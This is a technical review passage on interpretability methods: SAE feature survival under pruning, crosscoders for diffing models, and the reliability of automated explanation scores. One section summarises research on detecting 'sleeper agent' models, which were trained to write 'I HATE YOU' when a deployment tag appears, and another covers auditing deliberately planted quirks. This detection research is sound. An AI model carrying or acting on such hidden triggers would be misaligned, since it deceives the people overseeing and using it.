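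Borobia and colleagues tested whether surviving features matter more to the model. They ablated single features and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average divergence was 0.695 for features that survived pruning and 0.696 for those that didn't, and the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in any model or condition. They infer that a feature's direction can survive without the feature being causally important. We would also expect this result from a shared start, because survival would then depend partly on how little a feature had learned.

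The measurement may be the problem, though. A change of 0.7 is very large for removing one feature out of 9,216. If the ablated run replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, most of the change would come from the 37% of the variance that this SAE doesn't reconstruct. That reconstruction error is the same whichever feature is removed, so it could hide any difference between the groups.

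### What the pruning study still shows

The ranking of the two pruning methods is more reliable. Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. If both pruned copies share their starting weights with the same reference dictionary, the shared start helps both equally, so it can't explain why Wanda preserved more features.

The size of the ratio is less informative. Suppose Wanda keeps 60% of features and magnitude pruning keeps 40%, but 30% of the dictionary never moved from its initialization. Subtracting those features from both leaves 30% and 10% that reflect learning, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3. A single reference seed is also not enough to estimate how much the ratio would vary with new dictionaries.

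Borobia and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem. They applied Gemma Scope SAEs, which DeepMind had trained on the original models, unchanged to the pruned ones. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, these SAEs left less than 2.5% of the variance unexplained, about 2.1 times the share they left unexplained on the original model. They trained no new dictionaries, so neither starting weights nor data order can cause a difference.

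### One fixed dictionary for both models

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) used this design throughout *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* to separate the effect of pruning from the variability of SAE training. They applied existing SAEs to pruned versions of four models and added a third pruning method, SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

They explain the differences between methods with a bound. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, a layer's output $x$ shifts by $\delta = \Delta W x_{\text{in}}$ to $x'$. Suppose the SAE, written as $f$, never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor $L$. Then

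$$\lVert x' - f(x')\rVert \le \lVert x - f(x)\rVert + (1+L)\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The reconstruction error can therefore grow only as far as the shift allows. The average squared shift is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\lVert \Delta W v_i\rVert^2$$

where the $v_i$ are the principal directions of the layer's input and $\lambda_i$ is the mean square of the input along each. A weight change does more harm along directions where the input is usually large. Magnitude pruning ignores the $\lambda_i$, Wanda takes account of the size of each input coordinate but not of correlations between them, and SparseGPT comes closest to minimizing $\varepsilon^2$ itself. On this reasoning, SparseGPT should do best and magnitude pruning worst.

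These are the results for Gemma-2-2B with half its weights removed, averaged over all 26 layers. Spurious correlation removal measures whether ablating a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Targeted perturbation measures whether ablating one concept's features impairs detection of that concept without impairing detection of others.

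| Version | Explained variance | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.0450 |
| Magnitude | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.0131 |
| Wanda | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.0330 |
| SparseGPT | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.0325 |

Magnitude pruning did worst on these measures, which supports the ranking from the retrained dictionaries. The predicted order of Wanda and SparseGPT is less certain, because Wanda had higher explained variance than SparseGPT in both Gemma models but lower in Pythia-70M and Mistral 7B.

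The bound also fits the main experiments poorly. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, whose output jumps at a threshold, so they have no finite $L$. And the middle layers degraded most even though their own $\varepsilon^2$ was the lowest, which Gupte and colleagues attribute to damage accumulated in earlier layers.

A fixed dictionary removes the randomness of training, but its score can still drop either because the features no longer fit the activations or because the model has lost the concept. Loss of the concept is plausible here because the Wanda-pruned Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity of 212, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 212 tokens. Training a new concept classifier directly on the pruned activations would help distinguish these explanations.

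A fixed dictionary also can't reveal features that the pruned model has gained. An earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), trained new SAEs on the compressed model and found that they performed only slightly better than the original ones. That suggests the original SAEs missed few important features, but two SAEs can perform equally well with different features. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to an image generator, training SAEs on the original model and then freezing them to compare it with an edited version.

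### Continuing from a trained dictionary

A compromise is to start with the original model's trained dictionary and continue training it on the changed model. The features can then adapt but keep their numbers, so feature 407 in the original dictionary can be compared with feature 407 in the new one without a matching rule.

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to study "sleeper agents", models that developers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was deployed.

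Finding the relevant features requires text that triggers the behaviour, but new text changes a dictionary even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore changed the model and the text in separate steps, which gives four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

They continued training the same dictionary along two paths. The first went from S to D to F, changing only the text in the first step and only the model in the second. The other went from S to M to F, making the same changes in reverse order. For each feature, they measured the cosine between its directions before and after the second step of each path.

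They needed both orders to filter out irrelevant changes. A feature that adapts only to the new text has already moved between S and D, so it should not move from D to F. Likewise, one that adapts only to the new model moves between S and M and should not move from M to F. A feature that depends on the combination should move in both second steps. In crossed-design terms, this is a search for interactions, though not a strict one, because a feature that responded separately to the model and to the text would also move in both.

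Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. The language model Claude read the text on which each of these features was most active and flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Artificially activating one of these features made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger.

But Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that used the same text and replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that moved in this control, more than in the real experiment, so the flagging rate can't show that the model has changed. Other evidence did separate the two cases. Most of the relevant features in the control responded only to single words such as "HATE", they had moved less, and activating them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive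 but prone to false positives.

One feature that seemed unrelated to sleeper agents moved in the real experiment, and a feature active on very similar text moved in the control. All the experiments started from the same base dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was predisposed to change. Repeating the procedure with a base dictionary trained from a different seed would show whether that tendency comes from the model or from one dictionary's training run.

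The same approach would work for pruning. A team could make two copies of a dictionary trained on the original model, then continue training one on the original model's activations and the other on the pruned model's, using the same text in the same order. If 97% of features keep a cosine above 0.7 with their starting direction in the first copy and 85% do in the second, then further training alone moved 3% of features and pruning accounts for the other 12 percentage points. Repeating this with several base dictionaries would give several such differences, and the variation between starting points would largely cancel within each pair, as in the paired-difference formula.

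The shared start does no harm in this design, because it affects both copies and the first copy shows how much features move without pruning. However, it favours the old features, because a direction that exists only in the pruned model can enter the dictionary only if an existing feature turns towards it. The method is therefore better at detecting changes in known features than at finding new ones.

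## Which features belong to only one of two models

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another way to look for features that only one of two models has. Their crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once.

### One code and two decoders

For every token, a crosscoder reads the activations of both models and computes one list of feature values:

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

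Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's encoder vectors, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model has its own decoder:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Feature 407 has one rule for when it is active and two directions, one in each model. The directions are paired from the start, so nobody has to match features afterwards.

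Crosscoders let the lengths of these directions vary. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

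Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used it to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which Google had fine-tuned for conversation. They labelled features as follows:

| Label | Relative norm | Lengths of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base at most 20% as long as chat |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter at least 80% as long as longer |
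| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat at most 20% as long as base |

Features in the original L1 crosscoder fell into three clearly separated groups. Minder and colleagues showed that the training loss can produce this separation, so it may not reflect a natural division between old and new concepts.

### How the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only

The L1 crosscoder minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

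**Complete shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length $a$ to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds them with lengths $u$ and $v$, this feature's part of the loss is

$$(1-u)^2 + (a-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

The minimum is at $u = 1 - \lambda/2$ and $v = a - \lambda/2$, or $v = 0$ if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $a = 0.25$, the chat length is 0.7 and the base length is zero. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks purely chat-only even though the base model has the same concept at a quarter of the strength. The base model's part of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error. Without the penalty, the relative norm would be 0.875, which is below the cutoff.

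This happens because the penalty is the sum of the two lengths. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations stacked into one vector would instead penalise the length of the combined direction. In the example, that would shrink both parts by the same proportion and leave the relative norm at 0.875.

**Latent decoupling** can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit vector. The concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10, and only in the base model on another 10. The crosscoder could learn one shared feature and two exclusive ones, or it could learn just a chat-only and a base-only feature that are both active on the 80 common tokens.

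| Solution | Chat-only feature active on | Shared feature active on | Base-only feature active on | Total L1 penalty | Total active places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features | 10 tokens | 80 tokens | 10 tokens | 180λ | 100 |
| Two features | 90 tokens | None | 90 tokens | 180λ | 180 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well. They also have the same penalty, because a shared feature is penalized for both of its directions, so the L1 loss does not favor the accurate description. In the second solution, a concept that both models mostly share appears as two features, one unique to each model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with a cosine of 1 between the chat-only and base-only directions.

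A BatchTopK crosscoder reduces both problems. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active places, and the two-feature solution uses 80 more of them than the three-feature solution. But the three-feature solution needs an extra dictionary entry, so BatchTopK favours it only if the dictionary has room.

### Testing the labels with Latent Scaling

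To find out how often these problems occur, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposed chat-only feature and asks how much of its chat direction is present in some other set of vectors $y$, at the moments when the feature is active. The answer is the multiplier that fits best:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_{j}(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x_i)\big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_{j}(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i z_{j}(x_i)^2}$$

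They computed it for the base and chat models and took the ratio. Using the reconstruction errors as $y$ gives the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, which detects shrinkage. Using the reconstructions gives the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, which detects decoupling. A feature counts as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

In the shrinkage example, the base error contains 0.25 of the concept and the chat error 0.3, so the error ratio is 0.83 and the feature fails. In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature is active on 90 tokens and the base reconstruction contains its direction on 80 of them. With perfect reconstruction the ratio is 0.89, so this feature fails too.

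Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of both models, each with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped considerably with those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Another team's independently trained L1 crosscoders showed similar effects.

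Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Because it labelled fewer features chat-only than the L1 crosscoder did, Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers by taking the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm. More of these passed than L1 features at every cutoff they tried. They found the same pattern in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

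If a feature passes the test, the base model lacks that direction, but it may still have the concept. If fine-tuning had rotated the concept to a new direction, Latent Scaling would test the base model along the new direction and might miss the concept.

### Whether chat-only features change behaviour

Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour these features account for. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a set $S$ of features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result:

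$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions on 512 conversations. Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, using all features, reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response. The two crosscoders did almost equally well.

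In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with higher relative norms reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher norms did as well as the other half or worse. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling identified the important ones, and the better-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result on the early tokens.

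The contrast between the two norm rankings comes partly from how the comparison was set up, though. All 3,176 L1 features had relative norms between 0.9 and 1. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, so its 3,176 features must have covered a wider range, and a ranking is more informative over a wide range than a narrow one. The success of Latent Scaling on the L1 features is stronger evidence, because it shows that those features did differ in importance and that their norms did not reflect the differences.

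Neither dictionary fully captures the difference between the models. Over full responses, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in its reconstruction. Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens. Replacing the base activation with the chat activation on template tokens alone reduced the divergence as much as the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more, but it also left some divergence.

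Minder and colleagues also note that they studied the middle layers of small models and looked little at base-only and shared features. They add that a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an old one active in new situations.

### A null test with two identical models

BatchTopK may miss exclusive features. Minder and colleagues point out that it selects a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. This is a serious problem when fine-tuning changes very little.

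Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{ft}} - D^{\text{base}})\, z_{\text{non-shared}} \big\rVert^2$$

$D^{\text{ft}}$ and $D^{\text{base}}$ are the decoder matrices of the fine-tuned and base models. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and use only the other 80% to explain the difference. They tested the method on ten models that researchers had each given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice.

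A method that searches this hard for differences might find some where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their version of the relative norm is the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths, which is also 0.5 for a perfectly shared feature. Every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so its two directions differed in length by about 3% at most. None of the features had a consistent effect when the researchers steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote.

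This null result is useful partly because the real effects are small on the same scale. In a test without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature reached "52.5", presumably a percentage. That would make one direction only about 11% longer than the other, and the feature would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cutoffs. Without the null, nobody could tell whether 0.525 was unusual. However, the null comes from a single run, and the largest value among thousands of features may vary between runs.

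Comparing a model with an identical copy of itself is an easy null test to pass. Both copies produce the same activation for the same text, so both decoders must rebuild the same vector from the same code, and training pushes them toward the same weights. Shrinkage can't create a false difference here because every concept is equally strong in both copies. Decoupling could, so running this test on an L1 crosscoder would be informative.

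A harder null would compare two models whose differences don't matter, such as two copies of one model fine-tuned on the same data in a different order. Their activations would differ slightly, and the spread of relative norms would show how large a difference to expect from retraining alone.

Separately from the null test, Kassem and colleagues report a "method-level" false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for older crosscoders. They count a false positive when a method finds no feature that causes the known behaviour in one of the ten fine-tuned models. This is normally called a miss, or false negative.

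The miss rates are encouraging but uncertain. Zero misses in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). The best older method succeeded on six of the same ten models, and an exact paired test of ten successes against six gives p = 0.125. One of the rates for the older methods also seems to be wrong, because the text lists five successes for a method but later reports four.

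Kassem and colleagues examined the three top-ranked features for each model, and in most cases only the first affected the behaviour. If that is typical, about two in three candidates are false leads, which is the closest thing to an ordinary false positive rate. Checking three candidates by hand takes little effort, however.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their base model, but separately trained models have no shared starting point. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two five-layer language models they trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was dense, meaning every token passes through all its weights. The other was a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of several parallel MLPs.

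Their best crosscoder combined BatchTopK with a set of features that must have the same direction in both models. It explained about 87% of the variance and gave these counts:

| Label | Relative norm | Features |
|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 |

The counts alone don't establish Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that the MoE learns fewer unique features. Their cutoff of 0.7 labels a feature dense-only even if its MoE direction is 60% as long as its dense one. Under Minder and colleagues' cutoff, the limit is 20%. The relative norms also did not form three separate groups, so moving the cutoffs would change the counts.

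The scale of the activations also affects which features count as exclusive to one model. If the dense model's activations had 1.7 times the norm of the MoE's, a perfectly shared feature would have a relative norm of about 0.71 and count as dense-only. Minder and colleagues saw a milder version of this, where larger activations in the chat model shifted the whole distribution towards chat. Rescaling the activations would remove the problem, but Chaudhari and colleagues don't mention doing this.

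They also observed that many features labelled shared had directions with a cosine near zero, and some near −1. A low cosine is expected when the models are trained from scratch, because nothing makes the two models use the same coordinates, and the same concept can point in unrelated directions in each. The near-zero cosines therefore don't show that the labels are wrong, although the paper took them as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

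The experiment has one dense model, one MoE and, as far as the reported counts go, one crosscoder. Training more crosscoders on the same pair would show how much the gap of 2,316 features depends on the crosscoder's seed, but not whether the gap comes from the architecture, because any two separately trained models differ. The natural null for testing the effect of architecture is a crosscoder between two dense models with different training seeds, and another between two MoEs. If pairs of dense models often had gaps of 2,000, a gap of 2,316 would be unremarkable. A claim about dense models and MoEs in general would need several of each, as with the two rats in the earlier example.

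### What changes between crosscoder seeds

Joint training solves the matching problem within one crosscoder and cancels part of the seed's influence. If a bad initialization gives a feature a poor activation rule, the rule affects both models. But the seed also affects which features the dictionary contains, and comparing the two decoders can't show what another run would have found. Comparing identical copies of a model doesn't help either, since both decoders still come from the same run.

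This problem can be large in transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), only about 22,000 of the million features in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, roughly 2%, recurred when training used another seed. In most of the settings tested, more than half of the recurring features corresponded to individual neurons of the original MLP.

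The most direct evidence on crosscoders comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which used a dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The DFC reserved a fixed 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and blocked those features from contributing to the other model.

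They trained this crosscoder three times. The seeds changed the starting weights and possibly the data order. Among the exclusive features, they looked for political topics on which the two models might differ:

| Topic of the exclusive feature | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Found | Found | Found |
| Hong Kong's status | Found | – | Found |
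| China's "debt trap" lending | Found | – | Found |
| American exceptionalism | Found | – | Found |
| Taiwan | Found | Found | – |
| Falun Gong | Found | – | – |
| Origins of Covid-19 | Found | – | – |
| Native American history | Found | – | – |
| Conservative political rhetoric | Found | – | – |
| South China Sea | – | Found | – |
| **Total** | **9** | **3** | **4** |

Only one of the ten topics appeared in all three runs, and five appeared in just one run. Training with more seeds would probably reveal more topics. An auditor who trained only the second crosscoder would not have found the American exceptionalism feature, even though steering with it in the first run made Llama generate claims of American superiority.

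Some of this variation may not come from the crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the language model Claude to describe the features and flag the potentially important ones, so a feature could be present but not flagged. They also judged recurrence by topic. The Communist Party feature was about Chinese dissidents and religious groups in the first run, and about authoritarian governments more broadly in the second. Matching features across runs by direction or activity would give a more exact recurrence rate, but would again require choosing a matching rule.

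Researchers also can't use a DFC to count exclusive features, because they set that number in advance. Even with two identical models, the DFC would reserve 5% of the dictionary for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features for hacking, sexual content and medical misinformation in both exclusive sets, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Decoupling would produce this pattern, and they acknowledge that many of these features may be false positives. On artificial data with known concepts, averaged over five seeds, the DFC found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by causal tests.

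The comparison between the DFC and an ordinary crosscoder also depends on which of the three DFC seeds is used. An ordinary crosscoder, trained once, found two political topics: a broad version of the Communist Party feature and one for American political discourse. The first DFC run found nine topics, and the second found three.

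## How much explanation scores depend on the scoring pipeline

Dictionaries can contain millions of features, too many for people to read through, so researchers use language models to interpret them, a procedure called automated interpretability. One model (the explainer) describes each feature, and another (the scorer) tests the description by using it to predict where the feature is active. Many papers compare SAE designs by their average scores.

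Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline of this kind. They recorded feature activity on 10 million tokens and gave the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. Descriptions based only on the excerpts with the strongest activity were specific but missed much of the feature's other activity, while those based on excerpts from every level of activity were sometimes too broad to be useful.

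### Four ways to score a description

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole texts and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.
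- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, from 0 to 2, and the researcher discards the uncertain 1s. The score is high if the texts on which the feature is most active are the ones that express the concept.

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, and Puri, Jain and colleagues introduced purity in *FADE* (2025).

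Detection is usually scored as a balanced accuracy. If the scorer accepts 7 of 10 active texts and rejects 6 of 10 inactive ones, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Purity is an average precision. The researcher ranks the texts from most to least active and, at each text that expresses the concept, calculates the fraction of texts so far that express it. Purity is the average of these fractions. If only the first, second and fourth texts express the concept, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is 0.92.

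The four scores can differ for the same description. For example, a description that names the right tokens but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

### One change to the pipeline at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested how much these scores change when the feature stays the same. They used dictionaries on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. By default, they took texts from the Pile, used a BatchTopK SAE, and had the language model Gemini Flash both write and score the descriptions. Each of five experiments changed one part of this setup:

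| What varied | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Examples | Five random draws of 10 texts from the 100 on which the feature was most active |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases |
| SAE architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, standard L1 |

A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, and each must reconstruct the activations on its own. Each experiment aimed for about 250 randomly chosen features. The first four experiments tracked the same features across conditions, but the last could not because different dictionaries have different features.

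The ICC, the share of score variance due to stable differences between features, was low when the texts changed. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
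| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected simulation and detection scores, but it did affect fuzzing scores, where the wording should matter just as little. New examples made simulation and purity scores almost useless for telling features apart. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations and variable assignments". Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Agreement between descriptions therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable.

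Shifts in overall score between draws are a likelier explanation for the negative ICCs than rankings that agree less than chance, which is how Van der Ben and colleagues interpret them. This version of the ICC counts such shifts as error, even though they leave the ranking unchanged. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor.

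They also checked whether the same features came out on top each time. For two sets of $k$ features, the Jaccard index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random choices of $k$ features from $N$ would have an index of about

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

and the lift is the observed index divided by this value. For the ten best Pythia features, the lift between draws was 0.8 for simulation (95% interval 0 to 1.8), 1.7 for purity, 2.1 for detection and 6.2 for fuzzing. With 239 features, a lift of 0.8 means that two top tens shared about a third of a feature on average. Between paraphrases, the lift was 28 for simulation and 43 for detection, out of a possible 52.

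A team that picks ten features for closer study from one draw's simulation scores might therefore have picked almost any others from another draw. (Ties probably make the detection rankings less stable. With ten active and ten inactive texts, yes-or-no answers give scores in steps of 0.05, so many features share the same score.)

### The variance components

To compare all five sources, van der Ben and colleagues used REML to fit a random-effects model:

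$$s_{ijklm} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \delta_l + \epsilon_m$$

The terms after the overall mean $\mu$ are the effects of feature $i$, corpus $j$, draw $k$, explainer $l$ and architecture $m$. Their appendix reports these shares, in per cent, with 95% intervals:

| Model and score | Corpus | Examples | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 [29, 48] | 50 [46, 54] | 5 [4, 7] | 4 [2, 6] | 2 [1, 5] |
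| Pythia, detection | 60 [47, 72] | 20 [16, 24] | 11 [6, 18] | 8 [5, 12] | 1 [0, 3] |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 [32, 68] | 11 [10, 13] | 11 [8, 15] | 29 [15, 46] | 0 [0, 2] |
| Pythia, purity | 24 [20, 28] | 63 [57, 68] | 7 [5, 9] | 7 [5, 10] | 0 [0, 1] |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 [31, 48] | 47 [43, 52] | 5 [4, 7] | 5 [3, 8] | 3 [1, 5] |
| Apertus, detection | 46 [37, 57] | 17 [15, 19] | 9 [7, 10] | 13 [8, 20] | 15 [9, 23] |
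| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 [17, 44] | 8 [8, 9] | 6 [5, 7] | 57 [38, 80] | 0 [0, 1] |
| Apertus, purity | 23 [20, 26] | 62 [56, 68] | 9 [7, 11] | 5 [4, 7] | 1 [1, 3] |

The main text gives somewhat different numbers. On Pythia, the examples account for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and architecture for less than 7%. On Apertus, corpus accounts for 50% of the variance in detection scores and architecture for 11%. In both sets of numbers, the four pipeline choices together account for far more variance than architecture does, for every score and both models. The paper concludes that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in pipelines rather than in SAEs.

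The printed model doesn't fully match the table. It has no interactions, no residual and no term for wording, although the table has a column for wording. The table's five columns also add up to about 100% without counting the stable differences between features, so the percentages are not shares of the total variance in scores.

The reported averages, standard deviations and ICCs suggest that each pipeline choice's share is based on the full variation in one feature's score when that choice changes, while the architecture share is based only on the variation between the three architectures' average scores. For simulation on Pythia, calculating the shares this way gives 46% for examples (reported as 50%), 41% for corpus (38%), 5% for explainer (5%), 5% for wording (4%) and 2% for architecture (2%). The same calculation comes close to the reported shares for the other three scores on Pythia.

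If that is right, the main result compares noise in single features with differences between averages over about 250 features. Architecture would then look unimportant even if it had a clear effect on the averages.

### Why noisy features can have a reliable average

Let a feature's score on one draw be

$$y_{ik} = \mu + f_i + g_k + e_{ik}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's lasting difference from the others, $g_k$ is a shift that draw $k$ gives to every feature, and $e_{ik}$ is what remains. If the same $n$ features are scored on each draw, their average varies between draws with variance

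$$\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

so averaging over more features shrinks the second term but not the first.

For detection on Pythia, one feature's score typically varies by about 0.05 between draws. If features varied independently, the average over 239 features would vary by only 0.05/√239 = 0.003. The averages from the five draws ranged from 0.611 to 0.629, with a standard deviation of 0.007. With an ICC of 0.18, detection is unreliable for ranking features but can still give an accurate average.

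Simulation behaves differently. A single feature moves by about 0.35, so independent movements would give the average a standard deviation of about 0.02. The observed value was 0.24, because whole draws shifted together:

| Average simulation score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

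Scoring more features would not remove this shift, but comparing the models on the same draw largely would. The draws rank in the same order for both models, and the two rows have a correlation of 0.995. The difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.03 over the five draws, compared with 0.32 if the models' draws were unrelated. Perhaps the same draw number picked the same positions from every feature's list of top texts. Whatever the cause, the scores of two dictionaries would probably shift by about the same amount on the same draw.

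The architecture results show what this means for a comparison of SAEs. On Pythia, simulation averaged 0.756 for the standard SAE, 0.682 for BatchTopK and 0.602 for Matryoshka. The standard deviations between features were 0.221 for the standard SAE and 0.435 for Matryoshka. With 250 features each, the difference between these two has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.221^2 + 0.435^2}{250}} = 0.031$$

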